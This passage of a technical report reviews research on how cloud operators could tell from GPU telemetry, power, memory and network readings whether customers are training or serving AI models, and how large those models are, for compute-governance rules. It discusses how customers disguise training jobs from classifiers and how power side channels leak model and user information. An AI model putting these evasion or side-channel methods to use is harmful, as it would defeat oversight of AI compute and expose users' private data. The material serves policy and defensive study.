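| 10 MB | 86.4% |
| 50 MB | 42.6% |
| 100 MB | 16.9% |

A random guess among eight families would be right 12.5% of the time. Interference from other programs is less of a problem for an operator whose customer rents a whole GPU, because no other customer's program affects the reading. But the customer could add similar interference on purpose.

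### Transformer families from power and temperature

The Supercloud list has only two transformers. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested 16 transformers on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, using only power and temperature readings. They took seven readings a second for two minutes while each model processed inputs continuously. Larger models generally drew more power and heated the GPU faster.

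The researchers trained and tested their classifier five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the recordings.

| Prediction | Possible answers | Best of five tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of a language model | T5, MarianMT, Meta, Google | 95% | 89% |
| Family of a vision model | Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 91.25% | 84.75% |
| Attention heads in a T5 model | 8, 12, 16 or 32 | 100% | 100% |
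| Encoder and decoder layers in a Meta language model | 12 or 24 of each | 100% | 100% |

The averages better indicate how well the method works. Four of the eight language models belong to the T5 family, so a classifier that always predicted "T5" would be right half the time.

Each of the four T5 models has a different number of attention heads, so predicting that number amounts to picking the model from a list of four. Chaudhuri and colleagues also built nine transformers and identified the number of heads with 100% accuracy and the number of layers with 96% to 100%. Every combination of heads and layers in the test also appeared in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on a configuration it hadn't seen, such as one with 20 layers.

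The method doesn't predict layer width or feed-forward width, so an observer couldn't calculate the parameter count from its output. None of the language models had more than about 3 billion parameters.

The conditions were also unusually controlled, because the GPU cooled to 28°C before each recording. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this cooling is unnecessary in practice because a server runs the same model continuously, but a GPU that is already warm won't show the same initial rise in temperature. Patwari and colleagues left temperature out because heat from one job still affected the readings during the next. Power has a similar weakness on a live server because it changes with the number of requests.

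The classifier still identified the language model's family with 89.25% accuracy on average when a matrix multiplication was running on the same GPU. NVIDIA responded that telemetry should be turned off in security-sensitive settings, such as confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the operator. An operator that follows this advice would lose these readings for the customers with the most reason to conceal what they run.

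### What a large cluster records

In normal operation, Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with 1,792 GPU servers, takes a reading every ten seconds through NVIDIA's DCGM interface. A one-minute window contains six samples, compared with 540 on the Supercloud. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyses 75,703 Perlmutter jobs from one month. Samsi and colleagues list two older public records, from Microsoft and from the Blue Waters supercomputer, with only one GPU sample per minute.

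Perlmutter's readings are taken less often than the Supercloud's but are more specific. They include how often each type of arithmetic unit is active (with a separate figure for the Tensor Cores), how often data moves to or from GPU memory, and how much traffic passes between GPUs. Cankur and colleagues used these readings to separate jobs limited by the GPU's arithmetic speed (compute-bound) from jobs limited by its memory speed (memory-bound).

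They estimate the arithmetic rate by multiplying the units' activity by their peak speed, and the memory rate by multiplying memory activity by peak bandwidth. A sample counts as compute-bound if:

(arithmetic activity × peak speed) ÷ (memory activity × peak bandwidth) > peak speed ÷ peak bandwidth

The peak values cancel out, which leaves a simple comparison:

arithmetic activity > memory activity

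If the arithmetic units are active 30% of the time and the memory 50%, the sample is memory-bound. Each job gets the label that applies to most of its samples. By this method, 81% of the jobs were memory-bound.

These labels are based on the activity of the units for 64-bit arithmetic, which is common in scientific simulation. Neural networks mostly use shorter formats, so a language model could look memory-bound only because it hardly uses the 64-bit units. Cankur and colleagues found similar proportions with the other types of unit, but for a neural network the comparison should use Tensor Core activity.

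Even then, the label describes how a customer is using a model and doesn't identify the model. As in the Wave example, a batch of *B* tokens needs about *B* operations per byte of weights read if each weight takes two bytes. An H200 can do about 174 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Ignoring attention and activations, any dense model would therefore be memory-bound below about 174 tokens and compute-bound above that, whether it has 7 billion or 70 billion parameters.

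Cankur and colleagues did not try to identify the programs. They point out that readings ten seconds apart can miss short peaks, and that monitoring data doesn't show which parts of a program are running. The memory readings could still give an upper limit on model size. Of the 2,947 jobs for which users requested 80 GB GPUs, 55% never used more than half of that memory.

Operators often don't need to know a model's name. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups programs by their power peaks and their use of arithmetic units and memory, so that an operator can predict how a new program will respond to a lower clock speed. Across 18 programs, including language models, the average error was 4% for power and 3% for performance. The method works because different programs can behave alike, but this similarity also makes them hard to tell apart.

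Their recordings also show how much detail slow monitoring loses. When Llama-3.1-8B processed a request on an AMD MI300X, prefill took about one second and decoding about two, with clearly different power patterns. Readings taken every ten seconds could miss the whole request.

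## Telling training from inference with one reading per second

The Supercloud classifiers were meant to identify a network. Rahman and Tajdari use similar readings for the simpler task of determining whether a GPU is training a model. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the customer's job, unlike collecting the counters that Wave needs.

### Three multiplications instead of one

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference because the backward pass adds two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One of the added multiplications calculates how the error depends on the layer's input, and the other calculates how it depends on the weights.

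Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint, because a customer can't avoid the extra energy use without giving up training. But an operator usually doesn't know how many tokens a GPU has processed, and inference on three million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as training on one million. Average power isn't enough to tell them apart either. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-PowerTrace* that power rises with the workload only until it nears the GPU's limit. Beyond that point, extra work mostly makes the job take longer.

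The number of operations per byte of memory traffic is another possible clue, but Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they checked on an H100 (35.3%) fell within the range for training. Prefill matched training almost exactly in some tests.

The sequence of events is more distinctive. Wang and colleagues recorded power every 100 milliseconds while GPUs fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) or served requests. A training step has a short forward pass and a longer backward pass, often repeated for several small batches, followed by an update of the weights. The program also occasionally saves a copy of the model, and power drops almost to idle. A busy inference server alternates between short bursts of prefill at high power and longer periods of decoding at lower power. Inference can also produce a regular, repeating pattern if requests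 start together and have answers of similar length, because they then finish together.

One reading per second is too slow to show much of this. Following a repeating pattern takes at least two readings per cycle, so an observer can't follow anything that repeats more often than once every two seconds. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second. In the paper's simulations of a whole data centre, a detector that looks for this cycle found at least 96% of undisguised training runs when a suitable meter took two or more readings per second, but 33% when it took one. The cycle is also faint on a single GPU, which has no other GPUs to wait for. On one A100, it changed the power by only about 0.4%. A classifier that gets one reading per second therefore probably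 relies on slower changes and on how the readings relate to each other.

### 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari ran their own jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to NVIDIA's B200, on machines with up to eight GPUs.

| Type of job | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, BERT, language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to look like other work |
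| Inference | 352 | Language models with up to 671 billion parameters, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle GPUs |

They recorded nine NVML values once a second. Two of these have misleading names. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilisation as the share of time in which at least one kernel was running, so a GPU can show 100% while most of its processors are idle. Memory utilisation is the share of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory, not the share of memory in use.

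For the main result, the researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each. These include averages, measures of variation, and how closely power, utilisation and memory match their values a few seconds earlier. A random forest of 400 decision trees then estimated the probability that each window showed training.

The classifier was right for 98.2% of windows. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows, with only five readings of each value, gave almost the same accuracy (98.15%).

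The researchers put all windows from a given run in either the training data or the test data, which avoids a weakness of the Supercloud studies. But different runs of the same program could still appear in both. In a stricter test, the researchers held back one undisguised program at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6%. This is better evidence that the classifier can handle a job it hasn't encountered.

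The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each and about 65 hours in total, so start-up makes up much of the data. A large training run lasts for weeks and spends almost none of that time starting up.

### False alarms when training is rare

A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a single GPU that serves requests all day and does no training would set off about 88 false alarms.

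The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common training is. The published rates imply that about 54% of the test windows showed training. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 windows, varying the share that show training.

| Share of windows with training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, as in the test | 5,341 | 141 | 97% |
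| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| None | 0 | 306 | 0% |

An operator could reduce false alarms by judging whole jobs instead of single windows. In an hour, a training job should set off alarms in about 119 of 120 windows. An inference job would set off about four if the errors were spread evenly across jobs, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But if the errors come from a few inference jobs that resemble training the whole time, waiting longer won't help. The published error rates are per window, so the operator can't tell from them how the errors are spread across jobs. The operator can also raise the probability at which the classifier sounds an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

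The false-positive rate on a commercial cluster could be quite different. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test inference servers with many simultaneous users, which are an important part of what a cloud operator would have to classify. They also report 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs, which is hard to reconcile with a 3.06% false-positive rate, since the inference and other non-training jobs were not disguised. The 3.06% may come from a classifier that had also learned from disguised training, which could make it more likely to mistake ordinary jobs for training.

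### GPU types missing from the training data

To test the method on unfamiliar hardware, the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU types and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy was 100% for every held-out type except the B200, for which the paper reports 99.80% in a table and 99.4% in the text.

These scores are higher than the 98.2% for all GPUs together, although the task should be harder. The classifier had probably already been trained on many of the same programs running on other GPU types. The test therefore shows that the method transfers to new GPUs, but it is weaker evidence that the method works on new programs.

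Classifiers trained on one data-centre GPU type stayed above 90% on other data-centre types, but those trained on one consumer GPU often fell below 50%. An operator with several GPU types could avoid most of this problem by collecting training examples on each. The experiments covered only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020.

### How memory readings helped

The classifier uses the amount of memory in several ways. Besides its average and variation, it calculates:

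- how quickly memory use rises or falls
- how much it changes in the first 30 seconds
- how long it takes to level off
- how closely it moves with power

Rahman and Tajdari say the last three measures, together with cumulative energy, helped catch the hardest disguised jobs on single GPUs. They added these measures during the study, after earlier versions had missed such jobs.

The version proposed for practical use works in two stages. The first decides whether a job is machine learning at all, partly from peak memory use. The second separates training from inference using only ratios and patterns over time. It leaves out absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed so that the classifier can't simply learn that large models or particular GPUs usually mean training.

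### Detection rates for disguised jobs

The researchers tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. The classifier detected every example of the disguises it had already learned from. In the more important test, they held back one family at a time from training, because a customer could invent a disguise the operator hasn't seen.

| Disguises held back from training | Detection rate |
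|---|---|
| Average, designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average, including those designed with access | 92.2% |
| Jobs on several GPUs | 99.6% or more |
| Hardest round, designed with access | 43 to 87% |

Detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families. Before it was trained on any disguised jobs, the classifier missed some disguises completely, so the high averages depend on varied training examples.

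Even flagging 43% of windows could be enough to expose a long job. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 52 windows in an hour, compared with four for an ordinary job at the average false-positive rate, again assuming that the errors are spread evenly. The results for several GPUs are the most relevant to large training runs, but none of the tests used more than one server, and all the disguises used standard PyTorch software. A developer who writes custom kernels might disguise a job better.

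### From "training" to an amount of computation

The method doesn't determine the model's size or architecture. It also doesn't estimate the total computation, which rules on large training runs often use as their threshold. For example, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

An operator can use its rental records to calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. An H200 has a listed peak of 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 1,000 of them could perform at most 2.2 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, about a 46th of that threshold. This calculation would show that many customers stayed below the threshold. For a customer with 100,000 GPUs, the maximum is above the threshold, so the calculation can't show whether the actual total was too.

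Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the same power readings can fit very different amounts of work, because the energy used per operation varies. On an A100, they measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The number format accounted for most of this range, a factor of 13.5, because multiplying 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit ones. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of about 1.9, since multiplying by zero, for instance, switches fewer transistors.

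An A100 that draws 240 watts for an hour uses 864,000 joules. That is enough for about 4.4 × 10^16 operations at the highest energy per operation, or 1.1 × 10^18 at the lowest, which is 25 times as many. Even a perfect power meter wouldn't narrow this range, because both jobs use the same energy.

The researchers then asked how much undeclared work a GPU's owner could hide from an inspector who has a power meter and knows the number format of the declared work. They measure this hidden work as a share of what the GPU could do in the same time in that format. In their experiments, two jobs used the same energy although one did extra work equal to 0.41 of this capacity. They calculated an upper limit of 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work in a shorter format runs faster. The limit falls to 0.059 only if the inspector can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, including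 clock speed, and make strong assumptions about the hidden work and the GPU's background power use.

An operator knows more than this inspector because NVML reports clock speeds. An operator who also knew that a job used 16-bit numbers could narrow the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and so estimate the number of operations from energy to within a factor of two. But that range comes from large matrix multiplications on one GPU model. Decoding uses more of its energy to move data, so its energy per operation could be well outside the range.

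### When the readings can't be trusted

If a regulator is checking the operator, the operator could forge the readings. For such cases, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes timed test tasks instead.

A probe outside the GPU can take measurements without the machine's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, at about ten million samples per second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because memory speed limits it and the current becomes quieter.

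The inference recordings contained only prefill, so the test didn't cover decoding. Gargiulo and Kulp misquote Rahman and Tajdari's average accuracy for disguised jobs as 98.2%. That figure is the accuracy over all jobs, and the average for disguised jobs is 92.2%.

Another approach is to record the work that the owner has declared and flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a current probe on one H200 and a model with 168 million parameters. The detector learned only from recordings of decoding, prefill and an idle GPU. It flagged at least 99.9% of training windows and all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle, so the test can't rule out a rate as high as six false alarms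 per hour of inference.

An alarm from this detector means that the GPU's activity is undeclared, but that activity may not be training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The method depends on complete and honest recordings. When Kimpson left the idle GPU out of them, the alarm was on almost continuously during idle periods, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But if training is running while the inspector makes the recordings, the detector can learn to accept it and miss later training without any visible sign of failure. The recordings also have to cover several days, because with a short reference from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of ordinary decoding on other days.

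## What a cloud operator could repeat under each type of service

An operator can repeat these results only if it can read the GPU's NVML values. Rahman and Tajdari assume a cloud service where it can, but on many rented GPUs it can't. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for companies that serve language models on rented hardware, in which the customer controls a virtual machine or a whole server, including the GPU driver, and the operator owns the hardware and the network around it. NVML gets its values from the driver, so the customer decides who can read them.

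### Who runs the driver

On a managed cluster such as the MIT Supercloud or Perlmutter, the operator runs the operating system, the driver and the scheduler, and customers submit jobs. The operator can read everything that NVML and DCGM report without asking the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. It reports that providers often collect readings such as processor utilisation to improve their services, although its summary table attributes this only to "some" providers.

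On a bare-metal server, the customer gets the whole machine and installs its own driver. The operator keeps the rental records and can measure the server's power and network traffic from outside. It also has the management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard for remote maintenance. In a white paper on confidential computing, NVIDIA gives GPU temperature and performance counters as examples of what this controller can access, but doesn't mention memory use. Counters read this way would probably be running totals, but Wave needs figures for individual kernels.

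The operator has about the same view when a virtual machine has a whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide* calls this pass-through and says the GPU bypasses the host's GPU manager, so only the driver inside the virtual machine can access it. As a result, nvidia-smi fails on the host once all the GPUs are in pass-through mode, which older NVIDIA release notes list as a known issue. The operator therefore can't read memory use with NVIDIA's usual host tools after handing over the GPU.

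Jain and colleagues cite two more invasive attacks. One copied the contents of GPU memory through a modified driver on another host, and the other rebuilt a neural network from its traffic on the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server. Both expose the model's weights, which is far more than an operator needs to check its size.

Operators can also divide one GPU among several virtual machines, and a manager on the host then reports on each of them. In the forum question *Nvidia-smi GPU metrics shows "combined" results when there are multiple vGPUs*, the host's output shows one virtual machine using 95% of an NVIDIA A16 and another using 0%. A sample query in NVIDIA's documentation also returns the virtual machine's name and driver version. Some of these readings are unreliable. The known issues NVIDIA listed in November 2026 include incorrect memory figures for virtual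 machines on some GPUs and idle A100s that show 100% utilisation. CUDA profilers also can't collect hardware metrics on virtual GPUs, which rules out Wave.

Confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the operator, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU and blocks the host from reading the virtual machine's memory. According to NVIDIA's white paper, it also disables the GPU's performance counters and limits the management controller to anonymous data about the card's health. A development mode turns the counters back on, but the GPU's signed status report shows when this mode is on, so an operator couldn't use it secretly. Jain, Go and Mahajan put the slowdown from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20% and write that most inference runs without it.

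If the customer runs the driver, the operator needs an agent, a small program inside the customer's system that sends out the readings. A customer with administrator rights can stop the agent or alter what it sends. The readings are therefore useful when the customer cooperates, but they are weak evidence about a customer who may be hiding something.

| Service | Available without the customer's help | Needs an agent | Profilers and performance counters |
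|---|---|---|---|
| Managed cluster | All NVML and DCGM readings, job records | Nothing | Available if the operator runs a profiler on the job |
| Bare-metal server | Rental records, server power, network traffic, some GPU readings through the management controller | Memory used, GPU utilisation | Customer decides |
| Virtual machine with whole GPUs | Same as bare metal | Memory used, GPU utilisation | Customer decides |
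| GPU divided among virtual machines | Also utilisation and memory for each virtual machine, with known errors | More reliable readings from inside the virtual machine | CUDA profilers can't collect hardware metrics |
| Confidential virtual machine | Rental records, server power, network traffic, card health | Memory used, GPU utilisation | Counters disabled outside development mode |

### The eight cases compared

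The last column of the next table lists services on which an operator could repeat a result without the customer's help. If the customer agrees to run an agent or a profiler, the operator could also repeat most of the managed-cluster results on bare-metal servers and whole-GPU virtual machines.

| Case | Signal | Access needed | Question answered | Best result | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
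| Memory in use | GPU memory reserved | NVML | How large could the model be? | An upper limit | Managed clusters; divided GPUs, with some errors |
| Cache Telepathy | CPU cache timing | A program on the same processor | What are the layer dimensions? | 16 possible designs left for VGG-16 | None for GPU jobs |
| DeepSniffer | Kernel times and memory traffic | Performance counters or a bus probe | What is the sequence of layers? | Error rate of 0.017 on VGG-19 | Managed clusters, with a profiler |
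| Leaky DNN | Delays when a GPU switches jobs | A program on the same GPU | What are the layers? | Layer types, order and some dimensions | GPUs that alternate between jobs, with a test program that slows the customer |
| InferNet | Kernel names, counts and times | Profiler | Which known model is it? | 100% on 60 models | Managed clusters, with a profiler |
| Wave | Operations and bytes per kernel | Performance counters | Is the claimed size true? | Tested on claims 25% too high or too low | Managed clusters, with a profiler |
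| MIT Supercloud | Seven status readings | NVML | Which of 26 networks is it? | 95%, probably less on new jobs | Managed clusters |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine status readings | NVML | Is it training? | 98.2% | Managed clusters |

Most of these methods rely on repetition. A network's layers repeat within each pass, and the passes repeat for as long as the job runs, so an observer can average out noise and count what recurs. Most also assume standard software. Cache Telepathy needs a known matrix library, InferNet needs familiar kernel names, and an estimate from memory depends on how many bytes the training software stores per parameter. A developer who writes custom kernels or merges all the kernels into one weakens several of these methods.

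The methods differ most when the model is new. Cache Telepathy and Wave calculate dimensions or sizes from counts, so they can in principle describe a model that isn't on a list of known designs. InferNet and the Supercloud classifiers can only match a recording to such a list. Routine readings allow only this kind of matching, and customers developing the largest models are the least likely to have their designs on the list.

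A declaration from the customer can make up for part of this, because checking a stated answer is much easier than finding it among all possible designs. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider record labelled workloads on each hardware configuration suitable for training the largest models. The provider would then ask customers who rent one to declare what they are running, compare the declaration with an automatic classifier's answer, and investigate when confidence is low.

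### One training job on three services

Suppose a customer spends 30 days training a new language model on 128 rented servers with eight 80 GB H100s each. The model has 32 billion parameters and the same dimensions as Qwen2.5-32B. Each server holds a complete copy of the model, divided among its eight GPUs, and the servers average their gradients after every step. A step takes four seconds.

| Question | Managed cluster | Bare-metal servers | Confidential virtual machines |
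|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training; almost certain | Training; very likely | Training; very likely |
| Size | About 32 billion parameters; moderate confidence | Same estimate; moderate confidence | Same estimate; moderate to low confidence |
| Architecture | Number of layers and some widths, with a profiler; otherwise unknown | Unknown without the customer's help | Unknown without the customer's help |
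| Batch size | About 6 to 11 million tokens per step; low confidence | Same estimate; low confidence | Same estimate; low confidence |

The managed cluster gives the clearest evidence of training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier rarely missed training on several GPUs in one server, even when it was disguised. A month of synchronised work on 1,024 GPUs would be hard to explain as anything other than training.

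On bare-metal servers, the operator has no NVML readings and has to rely on evidence from outside the server. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to show steady use of many GPUs, regular communication patterns between servers, and little internet traffic. A current sensor like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used could add direct evidence, since the operator owns the power cables. Their classifier did almost as well when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so cheaper equipment might be enough. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would be expensive for a customer with 1,024 GPUs.

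Memory readings narrow the size estimate only slightly. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 640 GB of GPU memory in a server can hold the training state of at most 40 billion parameters. If NVML shows 72 GB in use on each GPU, the limit falls only to 36 billion. Both limits assume the operator knows that each server holds its own copy of the model. If the customer had spread one model over all 128 servers, 72 GB per GPU would be enough for 4.6 trillion parameters.

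Network traffic could give a better estimate. With a common averaging method, called ring all-reduce, each server sends about twice the size of the gradients in every step:

bytes sent per server per step ≈ 2 × 2 bytes × parameters

If training generates four bytes of network traffic per parameter at each step, a model with 32 billion parameters generates 128 GB per step. An operator who measured this traffic could divide it by four to recover the parameter count. The divisor would be wrong if the customer used 32-bit gradients, compressed the gradients or split the weights across servers. None of the eight cases tested this calculation. It requires network counters fine enough to separate the steps, but no access to the servers or the driver.

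The operator can then estimate the batch size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so:

tokens per step ≈ GPUs × operations per second per GPU × step time ÷ (6 × parameters)

If each GPU runs at 40% of 10^15 operations per second, the estimated batch size is 8.5 million tokens. At 30% it is 6.4 million, and at 50% it is 10.7 million. Any error in the parameter count carries over to the batch size. The formula gives only the total number of tokens, so 8.5 million could be about 2,080 texts of 4,096 tokens or 260 texts of 32,768.

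Architecture is the hardest thing to infer on all three services. A classifier trained on the Supercloud recordings would label the job with one of 26 names, none of which would be correct. On the managed cluster, a profiler that recorded one step could show the 64 repeated layers, and counters could help recover their widths. But the operator would have to intervene in the customer's job, and reading the counters would disrupt the communication that training depends on.

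Confidential computing prevents the operator from profiling the GPUs, but the operator can still observe much from outside the virtual machine. NVIDIA supports it on eight-GPU servers by assigning all eight GPUs to one virtual machine. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 don't encrypt traffic between the GPUs, while Blackwell GPUs do. Traffic between servers passes through the operator's switches, and encryption hides its contents but usually not its volume. The customer could send dummy data to inflate that volume, but this would slow the work somewhat. NVIDIA's protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, and Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test their sensor on a GPU in confidential mode.

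### What the bill shows

Every commercial operator knows how many GPUs a customer rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues call the resulting estimate a theoretical compute budget:

operations = GPUs × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

At 40% of their peak of about 10^15 operations per second each, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They need 25 million seconds, or roughly 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

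| Share of peak achieved | Days to reach 10^25 operations | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 116 |
| 40% | 29 | 289 |
| 20% | 58 | 579 |

The bill doesn't show what share of peak the GPUs reached, so only the first row gives a firm limit. A customer who rented these GPUs for 100 days can't have reached 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled the peak, reaching that total would take at least 58 days. In the example with 1,024 GPUs, the customer could have performed at most 2.7 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The operator can therefore rule out a run of 10^25 operations on its own servers without looking at the job.

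Small assumptions can noticeably change the estimate. Heim and colleagues give about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak as an example of a run of 10^26 operations. If each GPU's peak is 10^15 operations per second, those GPUs would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 would be enough. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a lower peak.

An operator with access to the GPUs could replace the assumed share with a measurement. Heim and colleagues suggest multiplying the processor cores' utilisation by their peak capacity. NVML's GPU utilisation is too crude for this calculation, but DCGM's Tensor Core activity, which Perlmutter records, is closer to the required measure.

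The 10^26 figure comes from US Executive Order 14110, whose reporting rule ended in January 2025. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order also covered clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that capacity. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, and it requires their developers to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. As of April 2026, Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to check the computation that developers report.

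Billing records could provide part of such a check, and Ansari rates them as usable now. But each operator has only its own records, and a developer with its own data centre may have no bill. A customer can also stay below the threshold on each cloud by training on several in turn. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer who needs 10^26 operations in a reasonable time must rent an unusually large cluster somewhere.

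### Whether existing data are enough

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud operators should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They say operators already hold most of the data needed to determine whether a large job is training or inference, which they rate as likely feasible, and how much computation it uses, which they rate as feasible. More detailed checks, such as identifying the architecture or training data a customer used, would almost always require knowledge of the customer's code or data.

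The 2024 evidence for telling training from inference was weaker than this suggests. Heim and colleagues cite the 95% accuracy that classifiers reached on the MIT Supercloud recordings. Those classifiers identified which network each job used, and all the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the result doesn't show whether they could recognise training. Ansari cites the same figure as the accuracy for identifying AI training. Heim and colleagues, however, warn that the labelled jobs may not be representative, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

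*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) accepts that operators collect a wide variety of data but treats reliable classification as an unsolved problem. A classifier would have to keep working as hardware, software and algorithms change, and even when customers add noise to their GPU use or split a job across several accounts and providers.

In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari directly tested whether training can be distinguished from inference, even when customers try to hide it. Ansari had described such a test as missing two months earlier. Their results make the claim by Heim and colleagues much more credible for managed clusters. However, the results don't show how many false alarms a busy commercial service would produce, and they depend on NVML readings that many operators can't get. For bare-metal servers, the claim still rests mainly on power, network traffic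 and rental size.

The claim about detailed checks also needs qualifying. It is accurate for routine data, since none of the experiments recovered the dimensions of an unfamiliar model from status readings. But DeepSniffer inferred layer sequences without access to code or weights, and Wave was designed to check a model's size without that access. An operator lacks the detailed measurements these checks need, but could collect them in some cases. None of the eight methods, however, was designed to show what data a customer trained on or whether the customer carried out a safety evaluation.

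Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could instead use confidential computing to prove selected facts about a job while keeping the rest secret. NVIDIA's white paper describes a proof that covers the identity and configuration of the hardware and firmware, so a customer who wanted to prove a model's size would need additional software that both sides trust. Another option is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts operations. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that do this, but they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so a determined owner might manipulate them. He says secure meters still need research and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

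### Architecture as a trade secret

Customers may object to detailed monitoring even if it works. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that companies may fear for their trade secrets and that governments could use monitoring hardware for surveillance. An unpublished architecture can be a trade secret because knowing it may save a competitor months of experiments. Some cloud operators, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop their own AI models and could use a tool meant to check a customer's architecture for a regulator to copy it.

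Rahman and Tajdari argue that NVML readings preserve privacy because the classifier never accesses code, weights or training data. Collecting these readings is less intrusive than inspecting the customer's files, but they can still reveal information that the observer never accesses directly. In *Energon*, a classifier used power and temperature alone to distinguish transformers with different numbers of layers, but only among configurations it had already encountered.

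Power readings can also contain information about a model's users. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers called a recurrent state. They ran one such model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, in one partition of an A100. An ordinary user account with no access to that partition read the whole GPU's power draw through NVML every 20 milliseconds.

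Granite-4.0-H-Tiny is a mixture-of-experts model. When it processes the same public text after different private conversations, it may choose different experts, which changes how long the computation takes. The observer can detect this change by timing when power drops. Fu and colleagues used these timing differences to estimate the ages of 60 fictional authors from a published dataset. Their average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the typical age. In a more realistic test, where the observer sent the requests itself and the service kept complete conversations, the error was 9.6 years.

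The attack is slow, and the observer has to know the model, calibrate the measurements and have the model process the same public text many times. In the first test, this took more than five minutes per author. The attack still matters to operators that divide GPUs among customers, because Fu and colleagues also found that an ordinary program confined to one partition could read the whole GPU's power. They recommend treating this reading as customer data. In response to *Energon*, NVIDIA had already advised operators to disable telemetry on partitioned GPUs. According to Fu and colleagues, *Veiled Pathways* also used NVML's readings of PCIe traffic to identify language models in another partition.

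Whole-GPU power is also less useful for oversight when several customers share a GPU, because the operator can't tell from the total which of them is training. The operator could let only its own staff see the readings, but that would not address a customer's objection to the operator having them.

Keeping less data would help more. An operator could run the classifier on each server, store only the answer and the total computation, and delete the readings after a few minutes. A regulator would still learn what it needs about training, and no recording would remain from which someone could later infer the architecture. But nobody could recheck a disputed alarm, so the operator might have to keep the readings from flagged jobs, including those of innocent customers.
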